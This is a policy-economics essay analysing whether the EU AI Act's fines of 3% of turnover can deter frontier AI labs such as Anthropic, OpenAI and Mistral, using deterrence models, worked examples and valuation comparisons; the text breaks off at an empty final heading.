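# Whether turnover-based fines can deter frontier AI developers

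## The fining power and what it takes for a fine to deter

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, passed in 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these companies. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can also request technical documentation, run evaluations and demand corrective steps.

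Turnover means a company's sales in a completed financial year. Basing fines on it is appealing because the fine grows with the company, whereas a fixed fine of a few million euros would hurt a start-up but be negligible for Google. But a company that breaks a rule usually benefits, either by saving the cost of complying or by releasing a product sooner. A fine deters only if the prospect of paying it outweighs that gain, and some of the gains in this industry are very large.

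### The companies and their duties

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some are standalone labs that do little besides AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the French company Mistral. Others are part of large groups with other businesses. Google, which belongs to Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, and so does Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. The difference matters a lot for a turnover-based fine, because a standalone lab's turnover is roughly what its models earn, while a group's turnover includes sales that have nothing to do with AI. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

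Under the Act, the company responsible for a model is its provider, which develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out some fairly light duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

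The Act imposes heavier duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations used in training. It lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as above the threshold, so OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all crossed it with models they have since replaced.

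For these models, *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission.

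Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to Help Net Security, the Commission lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address: help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

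How much a provider must do about any of these is much less clear. CSET calls the Act relatively vague on this point and observes that the words "assess and mitigate" don't make clear what providers must do in practice. A voluntary code of practice fills some of the gap. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as concrete practices that providers can rely on to comply with the systemic-risk duties. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

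### What Article 101 allows

*Recital 169*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the reason for the fining power: the duties on these providers should be enforceable, and fines are one means to that end. The power itself is in Article 101. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently did any of the following:

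- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, such as the duties just described;
- failed to supply a document or information that the Commission had requested, or supplied something incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission had requested, which might be a step to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, the withdrawal of the model from the market;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

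The same cap, 3% of turnover or €15 million, covers all four. The article sets no lower maximum for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, although Christoph reports one of 1% or €7.5 million.

This matters because withholding information is the obvious way to avoid a fine for something worse. Suppose a provider with a turnover of $20 billion has neglected a serious risk. If the maximum fine for refusing to hand over documents were 1% of turnover, or $200 million, the provider might do better to refuse, pay that fine, and leave the Commission to prove the neglect without the documents. Under the actual text, the maximum fine is $600 million both for refusing and for neglecting the risk.

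At a turnover of €500 million, 3% equals the fixed sum of €15 million. The percentage sets the cap for larger providers, while the fixed sum applies to smaller ones and can be much more than 3% of their turnover. The percentage is fairly low for EU digital law. Christoph gives the maximum as 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

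The Commission can fine a provider only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A provider that took proper care and still fell short of a duty has broken the Act, and the Commission can require it to fix the breach but cannot fine it. Negligence is easier to prove than intent because it requires no evidence of what anyone at the company knew or wanted. It does require agreement on what a careful provider would have done. This is harder to agree on for the duty to evaluate, because that duty refers to the state of the art, which keeps changing.

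When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and appropriateness. The same factors govern periodic penalty payments, which accrue for each day that a company fails to obey a decision. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, either to the Commission during a case or under a code of practice, but the article does not specify how much these should count. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

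Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond. After the decision, the provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase it, so in principle an appeal can leave the company worse off.

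### When a breach pays

Beccaria, Montesquieu and Bentham wrote about the economics of punishment in the eighteenth century, but after Bentham economists largely neglected the subject for well over a century. Becker (1974) revived it in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He treated offending as a choice like any other and argued that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better by it than by using his time and resources in some other way. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, so explaining crime doesn't require a special criminal psychology.

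Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, compress this into one line. Let g be what the offender gains, f the fine, and p the probability that the authorities catch and fine him. He commits the act if and only if

g > p × f

The product on the right is the expected fine. Polinsky and Shavell count the savings from skipping a precaution as part of the gain, and give the example of a firm that does not buy pollution control equipment. An AI developer that skips a safety evaluation is in much the same position.

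For a fine on an AI company the line needs two additions. The company pays the fine years after the breach, and a finding against it costs it other things besides. With both added, a breach does not pay when

p × (d × F + L) > G

where

- **G** is the gain from the breach, such as the cost of an evaluation the company did not run or the profit from releasing a model earlier;
- **p** is the chance that the breach ends in a sanction;
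- **F** is the fine the company finally pays, after any appeal, which the cap limits but does not determine;
- **d** is the discount for delay, a number between 0 and 1 that converts a payment some years off into its value today;
- **L** is everything else a finding costs the company, at today's value: lost customers, a lower share price, or a market order by which the Commission restricts or withdraws the model.

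Becker's version already had room for something like L. His f is the monetary equivalent of the punishment, whatever form the punishment takes.

Ignoring d and L, the condition is F > G/p, so a fine equal to the gain is too small unless the company is certain to pay it. If the Commission catches one breach in five, a company that commits five breaches keeps five gains and pays one fine on average, so the fine must exceed all five gains combined. Halving the chance of being caught doubles the necessary fine. Delay raises it further. To outweigh a gain of €10 million at p = 0.2, the fine must exceed €50 million if the company pays at once, and about €76 million if it pays in three years and discounts the future at 15% a year. Other losses lower the necessary fine. The full condition is F > (G/p − L)/d, so if L is large enough, the fine can be small or even zero.

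All of this assumes that the fine is meant to stop the breach, but economists often have a different purpose in mind. Becker notes that a punishment meant simply to deter would exceed the offender's gain, while one meant to fit the crime would equal the harm the offence does to everyone else. Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on harm. In their basic model, the best fine equals the harm, h, when enforcement is certain, and h/p when the offender is caught with probability p. A firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to have it carted away will then discharge it only if carting it away would cost more than the damage. The model counts the remaining breaches as worthwhile because it includes the offender's gain in social welfare along with everyone else's losses.

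A fine large enough to remove a developer's gain can differ greatly from one that reflects the expected harm. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer €1 million and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does €10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is €10 million. If the probability of being fined is p = 0.2, a fine just above €5 million removes the gain, while a fine that reflects the harm is €50 million. If the breach is instead worth €30 million, perhaps because the test would have delayed a launch, the fine must exceed €150 million to remove the gain. The harm-based fine is still €50 million, so the expected fine is only €10 million and the developer goes ahead.

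Article 101 does not specify whether fines should be based on the provider's gain or on the harm it causes. The word "dissuasive" supports using the gain, since a fine smaller than the expected gain dissuades nobody, while "gravity" and "proportionate" fit better with harm. The European Commission's listed factors for setting the amount include neither the provider's gain nor the chance of detection. The Commission could still consider both when judging whether a fine is dissuasive. But it would then have to defend in court a fine of five or ten times the company's gain, on the ground that most companies that do the same thing are not caught. A judge considering only the company being fined may find that hard to reconcile with proportionality.

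Polinsky and Shavell contrast strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays, with fault-based liability, under which only those who fell below a standard pay. If the threatened fine is high enough under a fault rule, everyone meets the standard, so the authorities can threaten large fines without having to impose them. But they need more information than under strict liability. As well as measuring the harm, they have to work out what the offender should have done, which in Polinsky and Shavell's model means knowing the offender's gain. Because fines for AI models require fault, the AI Office would need a view on how much testing and mitigation was enough.

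The simple condition assumes a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome and so treats a 20% chance of a $100 million fine the same as a 2% chance of a $1 billion fine. Becker shows that an offender who likes risk responds more to a change in the probability of a fine, while one who dislikes risk responds more to a change in its size. Judges and others with experience of the courts had long believed that certainty deters better than severity, and the studies Becker cites, of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, mostly supported them. We don't know whether this holds for the boards of AI companies, since people who commit those crimes are a poor guide to how executives behave. But a lab that has staked its future on being first may well like risk, and if it does, a large and unlikely fine will deter it less than the simple condition predicts.

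Companies may not make calculations of this kind, but Becker did not think his argument required them to. He rejected "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" as caricatures of economic theory. His argument requires only that breaches become less common as their expected cost rises, which is a modest assumption about firms with legal departments.

Enforcement costs money, while raising a fine costs little or nothing. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that, with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest way to reach any given level of deterrence is to set the fine as high as possible and spend less on detection. In their model, the offender's wealth limits the fine. If that wealth is less than h/p, even the largest possible fine deters too little, and the problem becomes serious when the harm exceeds everything a company owns. For a large AI company, the limit is far below its wealth,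 because the law caps the fine at 3% of one year's sales. Once the Commission reaches the cap, it can raise the expected fine only by catching more breaches or finishing its cases sooner, both of which cost more than raising the fine.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a turnover of $20 billion, so the cap is $600 million. The Commission imposes the full amount, which is the assumption most favourable to deterrence. A breach has a 20% chance of leading to this fine. The company pays three years after the breach, and it discounts future money at 15% a year because it believes it can earn about that much by investing in its own growth.

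Discounted at 15% a year for three years (a factor of 1/1.15³, or about 0.658), the $600 million fine is worth about $395 million on the day the company decides whether to comply. With a 0.2 probability of being fined, the expected cost is about $79 million. If nothing else is at stake, any breach worth more than that to the company is profitable.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about enforcement. The expected costs below all use the same $600 million fine and discount rate.

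| Chance of paying | Paid at once | Paid after three years | Paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | $39 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $120 million | $79 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $197 million | $149 million |
| 100% | $600 million | $395 million | $298 million |

The bottom row is the most relevant for large gains. With a three-year delay, a breach worth $400 million is profitable even if the company is certain that the Commission will catch it and impose the maximum fine. Because detection is already certain in this case, only a quicker decision or a larger L can deter the breach. At p = 0.2, deterring a gain of $500 million would take other losses of about $2.1 billion on top of the fine.

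The example leaves out sales growth. Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year", which most naturally means the year before the Commission's decision. If that reading is right, the cap changes with the company's sales while the case is pending. If sales grow by 15% a year, growth in the cap exactly cancels the 15% discount. If they grow faster, delay makes the maximum fine larger relative to the original gain. The $79 million figure is therefore too low for a developer whose sales are rising steeply, provided the Commission imposes the maximum fine.

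For every company to which the percentage applies, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales (3 per cent of 365 days is 10.95). In the example, the expected cost of $79 million equals about a day and a half of sales.

The maximum fine equals eleven days of sales. A company that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit would give up about 36 days of profit to pay it, and a company that makes no profit would have to use its reserves or money from its investors. Most managers would work hard to avoid such a fine, but whether it deters a violation also depends on what the company stands to gain. The maximum is large compared with the benefit of leaving out a required document, but very small compared with the value of a three-month lead over a competitor.

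### Cheap duties and costly duties

A developer that breaches a duty saves the cost of complying with it, which varies greatly from one duty to another. Writing documentation, running evaluations and reporting incidents take staff time and some computing. Mitigating a risk can require holding a model back until its safeguards work, or not releasing it at all, and the developer then loses whatever the model would have earned while it was held back.

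While the Act was still under negotiation, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the cheap duties would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The higher percentage is for a model trained with 10^24 operations at a total investment of about €61 million, and the lower is for a model trained with a hundred times as much compute at an investment of about €2 billion. The estimate for GPT-4 was 0.22% of some €457 million, or roughly €1 million.

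The Future Society calculated these figures by adding separate cost estimates. For internal evaluation of the smaller model, it assumed five extra full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, or €362,500. It assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It estimated external evaluation at about €101,000 to €410,000, based on expert interviews and the costs of comparable checks in other regulated industries. It then added a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, derived from the Commission's impact assessment. The total for the largest model is about €1.4 million.

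The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which negotiators later replaced. The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules and described its own method as back-of-the-envelope. The estimate also includes only evaluation, documentation and quality management. Article 55 now requires adequate protection against model theft, and protecting a model from a capable thief could easily cost more than those three combined.

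However, the estimate could be far too low without changing the comparison with fines. Thirty times €1.4 million is €42 million, still well below the fine's expected cost of $79 million in the worked example. Even a provider small enough for the €15 million cap would face an expected cost of about €2 million on the same assumptions about chance and delay. At the $600 million cap, a breach that saves €1.4 million stops being profitable once the chance of a fine passes roughly one in 280, treating euros and dollars as equal. If a company saves only the cost of the work by ignoring a cheap duty, a turnover-based fine is more than large enough to make it comply, even if enforcement is patchy and the actual fine falls well short of the maximum.

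The fine may not deter the developer in the example if complying means delaying a model. The developer takes in about $1.7 billion a month. If a one-month delay costs it more than $79 million, which is less than 5% of that month's sales, the delay costs more than the expected fine. If the fine were certain, the threshold would be about $395 million, or a week's sales. A new flagship model can plausibly be worth more than that per month to a company of this size, particularly when a rival is about to release its own.

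The costly duty, mitigating risk, is also the one the Act defines least precisely. Competent engineers will disagree about whether a provider has mitigated a risk sufficiently, whereas anyone can see whether it has filed a document. A provider that released a model too early will usually have a respectable argument that it did not. That makes negligence harder to prove and lowers p in the cases where G is highest. The gravity of such a breach should raise the fine, which helps, but only up to the cap.

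The cheap duties can also become expensive. An evaluation costs a few hundred thousand euros in salaries, but if it finds a dangerous capability, the company must either delay the launch or release the model knowing the risk, which would allow the Commission to call the breach intentional. A developer that suspects what a thorough test would find can avoid this choice by running a superficial one, which saves on salaries and keeps the launch on schedule. Incident reports have the same problem, since a candid report may trigger an investigation. A missing evaluation or an unreported public accident is fairly easy to notice, so p is high and a fine can deter the breach. A weak evaluation is much harder to catch if the report on it is of proper length and filed on time.

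## Standalone labs whose valuation far exceeds their turnover

The worked example used a developer with annual sales of $20 billion. No standalone lab sold that much in 2025, the year that sets the fine cap for any decision the Commission takes in 2026. Yet investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars and OpenAI at not much less, because they expect far larger sales in future. A cap based on one past year's sales may therefore be small compared with the sales a lab hopes to gain over the next ten years by breaking a rule.

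### The caps in 2026

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company had to publish them before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, turnover rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025. Three per cent of the 2025 figure is about $138 million.

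Much larger figures for Anthropic's sales are in circulation, but they can't be used to calculate the current cap. Some are run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, whereas Article 101 refers to a completed financial year. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports sales for the first half of 2026, which will affect the cap only from 2027.

OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, so its 2025 accounts became known through a leak. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites the Financial Times for turnover of about $13 billion and spending of $34 billion. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, puts turnover at $13.07 billion and adds that the Financial Times independently verified the audited documents and that OpenAI declined to comment on them. At that turnover, the cap is about $392 million.

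Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, but its fine would be capped at €15 million. That fixed sum is the cap for any company whose turnover is too low for the percentage to exceed it, which means below €500 million. Mistral's turnover for 2025 must have been below that level, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, put its run rate at a little over $400 million in February 2026, after sales had been rising steeply.

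| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in 2025 | $4.585 billion | $13.07 billion (leaked accounts) | under €500 million (inferred from run rate) |
| Fine cap in 2026 | $138 million | $392 million | €15 million |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $852 billion (early 2026) | €11.7 billion (September 2025) |
| Cap as a share of valuation | 0.009% | 0.046% | 0.13% |
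| Money raised at that valuation | $81.3 billion | $122 billion | €1.7 billion |
| Planned compute spending | $895 billion committed | about $600 billion by 2030 | €1.2 billion for data centres in Sweden |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.5 trillion including those that employees and others have a right to receive, both at the offer price of $83. First-day trading raised the larger figure to around $2 trillion. The cap is a little over 0.01% of the lowest valuation and a smaller share of the others.

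OpenAI's valuation is less certain. According to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*, which draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, the company has since raised $11 billion in the first stage of a new round, at a lower valuation than it had sought.

When the percentage applies, the maximum fine as a share of a company's valuation is 3% divided by the ratio of valuation to turnover. A company valued at three times its annual turnover therefore faces a maximum fine of 1% of its value. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is about 65 times its 2025 turnover, and Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about 327 times its own, so their maximum fines are about 0.05% and 0.009% of their value, respectively.

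The maximum fine is similarly small compared with spending on compute, the processing power that labs buy or rent. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within twelve months, or about $191 million a day. The maximum fine in 2026 equals about 17 hours of those payments. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company expects to pay perhaps another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

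### When sales outgrow the base

A maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals 10.95 days of sales in the year that sets the cap. If the lab's sales have grown since then, the fine equals fewer days of current sales. If they are now 3.5 times as high, for example, it equals about three days (10.95 / 3.5).

OpenAI comes close to fitting this description. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports sales of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual sales would be $40 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 turnover, so the cap equals about three and a half days of sales. The quarterly figure comes from press reports about an investor presentation, one of which relies on an unnamed source.

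Anthropic has grown so fast that the cap on its fine, $138 million, equals 18 hours of sales at its third-quarter rate. It sold about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and $16.96 billion in the third, or about $184 million a day.

But the maximum fine rises as a lab's turnover grows. If it is based on turnover in the year before the Commission's decision, the base year moves forward every January for a company whose financial year is the calendar year. Anthropic's own figures show how quickly this can change the maximum. The Commission had no power to fine in 2025, but the same formula can be applied to that year.

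| Year of the decision | Turnover in the preceding year | Fine cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (hypothetical) | $386 million | €15 million |
| 2026 | $4.585 billion | $138 million |
| 2027 | $33.2 billion in nine months; about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third | about $1.5 billion |

If Anthropic's sales merely hold steady for the rest of 2026, the cap on its fines will rise elevenfold in January 2027, from $138 million to about $1.5 billion. A case that the Commission opens now will probably not end before then, so $138 million is a poor guide to what the company risks by breaking a rule today. The increase also gives a fast-growing lab a reason to want a quick decision, whereas companies under investigation usually prefer delay.

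This catching up solves only part of the problem. The cap stays below eleven days of current sales until growth stops. It also remains small relative to the valuation. A fine of $1.5 billion is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic would need annual sales of $500 billion for the cap to reach even 1% of that valuation. If a lab breaks a rule to try to get ahead of its rivals and then loses its customers, its cap falls with its sales.

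### Labs with almost nothing to sell

A lab can raise billions before it has any customers. Advanced Machine Intelligence, the Paris company that Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It had only just begun work, so its turnover for 2025 was close to nil. Three per cent of that turnover would be far less than the fixed €15 million, so €15 million is the most the Commission could fine such a company.

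Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a larger example. It raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, despite having no product. A lab that has released nothing in the EU has no model there that could lead to a fine, so the low cap matters when it makes its first release. The maximum fine for the rest of that year would be €15 million, regardless of the model's capabilities or sales. If the release came in November, the following year's cap would reflect only two months of sales.

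In absolute terms, this is a serious gap, because a lab with $2 billion in new money can easily pay €15 million. Relative to a $32 billion valuation, however, the fixed sum is about 0.05%, treating euros and dollars as equal. That is about the same share as for OpenAI and five times the share for Anthropic. The mismatch between fine and valuation is worst for a lab that has just begun to grow very quickly, because its valuation has already risen but its turnover for the preceding year has not.

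### What an earlier release is worth

Anthropic's operations lost $693 million in the first half of 2026, yet a few months later investors were willing to value the company at more than a trillion dollars. They are paying for the position they expect it to hold in a very large industry. Anthropic encourages this view in its prospectus, which, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, tells investors that the company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models.

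If a lab's competitive position is worth that much, even a slight improvement in it is worth more than the cap. For example, 0.01% of $1.5 trillion is $150 million, which is more than Anthropic's maximum fine for 2026. Suppose a lab thinks that leading the industry in ten years would add $500 billion to its present value, and that releasing a model a month early raises its chance of leading by one percentage point. The early release is then worth $5 billion, about 36 times the 2026 cap and more than three times the likely cap for 2027.

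The assumed percentage point is the weak part of this argument. Nobody knows how much a month's lead changes a lab's prospects ten years later, and a rival may catch up within weeks. Valuations in this industry do react strongly to news. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. But they did so after learning financial details, while share prices were falling around the world, so the cut is little evidence of how much releasing a model early is worth.

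Sales give a better idea of what model quality is worth. Anthropic's sales rose by about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47% between the second and the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expects growth to speed up with the newer Opus 5.5. This is one observer's interpretation, and growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. But if it is even partly right, a few months with a weaker model cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales.

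By a rough calculation, a new model would have to raise Anthropic's sales by 5.4% for releasing it a month early to cover the maximum 2026 fine. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure, its largest cost, absorbed about 55 cents of each dollar of sales in the first half of the year. If the company keeps the other 45 cents, a 5.4% rise in sales earns it an extra $138 million in a month.

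By the same calculation, however, the model would have to raise sales by 59% to earn the likely 2027 cap of $1.5 billion in a month, which few releases do. With a 20% chance of a fine and a three-year wait before paying it, a rise of about 8% would be enough, which is much more plausible. So a fine that has caught up with turnover is a serious cost if the lab gains only one month's extra sales from a breach and believes it will probably have to pay. But if the breach gains the lab a better long-term position, the fine is small by comparison, even when payment is certain.

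A lab's managers have reason to care about its valuation because they regularly raise cash by selling new shares. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports around 956 million new shares, so the extra $5 above the top of the range raised roughly $4.8 billion before fees, about 35 times the company's 2026 cap. There is no suggestion that it broke a rule to get this price. But a lab that is about to raise money can gain a great deal from releasing an impressive model a few weeks sooner, and that is also when a delay for further safety work would hurt it most.

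Managers may still choose to give up some of this value. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Its co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. After the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe.

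If he keeps that promise, Anthropic has less to gain from a breach than its valuation suggests. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will voluntarily let in outside evaluators and will slow down further only if the whole industry does. The founders' control also means that shareholders could not vote them out over a large fine.

### Cash, new capital and disclosure

A company has to pay a fine in cash, so $138 million would hurt even a trillion-dollar company if it had no cash, but the largest labs have a great deal. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about a thousand times its 2026 cap, and then received about $79 billion from the share sale. OpenAI ended 2025 with a little over $50 billion in assets, about half of it in cash, and raised $122 billion after that. Its cap of $392 million was under 2% of the cash it held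 at the end of the year.

The effect on reported earnings would be easier to see. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A fine of $1.5 billion would have turned the second-quarter profit into a loss or nearly quadrupled the third-quarter loss. Analysts would probably treat the fine as a one-off cost and exclude it from their forecasts, but the finance director would still have to explain it.

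Anthropic has already made a payment eleven times the AI Act's 3% cap on fines. Its 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion, about a third of its turnover for the year, for the Bartz settlement with authors who sued over its use of pirated books. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

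The comparison is imperfect because a settlement ends a dispute, which removes a worry for investors, whereas a finding by the Commission might lead to further trouble. Still, if paying a third of annual sales did not prevent that funding round, paying 3% seems unlikely to prevent one.

A better reply is that loss-making labs need new capital, and investors can refuse to invest or insist on a lower share price. OpenAI is a good example. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was a reported $10.9 billion, almost exactly the amount it has raised so far in its new funding round, and it hopes to list its shares in 2027. If investors paid 1% less per share in a $100 billion offering, the company would raise $1 billion less, a loss far larger than its maximum fine. In that case the fine matters mainly because investors react to it, and their reaction belongs under L, the other losses from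 a finding.

Anthropic depends less on new money for now. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion. thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion. But its commitments equal about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's pace, and if growth disappoints, the company will have to go back to investors.

The need for capital can also encourage a breach. Investors will punish a lab immediately for a disappointing model, whereas any reaction to a fine may be three years away. A company that will run out of money within a year has to put survival ahead of avoiding a later fine.

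The last reply concerns listed companies, which must tell investors about their legal risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Anthropic warns in them that its models may develop faster than its safety measures, which would make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely.

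The listing process also led Anthropic to disclose figures it had not volunteered. According to National Law Review, the company left the table of contractual obligations empty in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. It completed the table only in the amendment of 2 November.

Such disclosure probably doesn't deter anything. Anthropic's filing contained 93 pages of risks, yet investors paid more per share than the company had originally asked. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, which investors are used to seeing.

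A particular investigation or fine would attract more attention than a general warning, but a company has to report only material legal proceedings, roughly those important enough to affect an investor's decision. SEC rules let a company leave out ordinary damages claims that amount to less than 10% of its current assets. For Anthropic, that threshold is more than $13 billion. It doesn't strictly apply to regulatory fines, which aren't damages claims, but it shows how small a $138 million fine is by the standards of securities law.

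Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little in the filing about risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public. This is a weakness in the disclosure argument, because securities law protects people who buy shares. If a lab neglects a danger to outsiders, its shareholders lose money only if the neglect leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business. Disclosure can make investors notice a penalty sooner, but it can't make a small penalty large enough to matter to them.

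### Why the law uses turnover

Turnover is a practical basis for the EU's fines, even for labs whose valuation is far higher. Auditors check turnover every year, and companies have trouble hiding it from them. It is also positive even when a company loses money. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in 2025, so a fine calculated as a share of profit would have been zero for each. A private company's valuation, by contrast, is based on the price a few investors agreed to pay in the last funding round, which may have been a year ago and on unusual terms.

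The Commission is also familiar with turnover from EU competition law, which has long capped fines at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Court of Justice has explained that the cap protects companies from fines that, given their size, they would foreseeably be unable to pay. This reasoning treats turnover as a measure of ability to pay. It is a fairly good measure for a cement maker or an airline, whose money comes from customers, but a much worse one for a lab that relies on investors' money. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held cash and short-term investments worth about 29 times its 2025 turnover.

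Competition authorities commonly base fines on sales, and economists have studied the drawbacks. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) finds that basing fines on revenue instead of illegal profit can make a cartel, a group of companies that agree to keep prices high, raise its price even further. At the price that maximises profit, a small increase hardly changes profit but does reduce revenue, because customers buy less. The cartel can therefore reduce its expected fine by charging more, which leaves its customers worse off than they would be with no fine at all.

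This effect should be negligible under the AI Act, too small for any lab to turn away customers. Each extra dollar of sales raises the maximum fine by three cents. If a lab has a 20% chance of paying that in three years, the expected cost today is about 0.4 cents.

Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo describe two other distortions that matter more here. One is that companies with high sales and low margins pay more, relative to what they gained, than companies with low sales and high margins. If two cartels each make €10 million in illegal profit, one on sales of €50 million and the other on sales of €500 million, a fine of 10% of sales equals half the first cartel's profit and five times the second's.

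Accounting differences can also change the cap on an AI lab's fine, even when the model and its risks are the same. A lab that sells its models through a cloud provider may record the customer's whole payment as turnover, or only the part it keeps, depending on which company counts as the seller under accounting rules.

The other distortion is that capping fines at a share of total turnover favours specialised companies over diversified ones. A company with only one business reaches its cap sooner than a company that runs the same business alongside many others. A standalone lab therefore faces a lower maximum fine than a large group with much greater turnover for the same breach with the same model.

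The argument for basing fines on turnover is that it is simple, courts will accept it, and it grows with the company after a delay. Turnover was never meant to measure what a company gains by breaking a rule. This matters little in most industries, because a company can seldom gain many times its annual sales from a breach in a year. But a lab that investors value at 65 or 327 times last year's sales can gain that much.

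### Other bases for a fine

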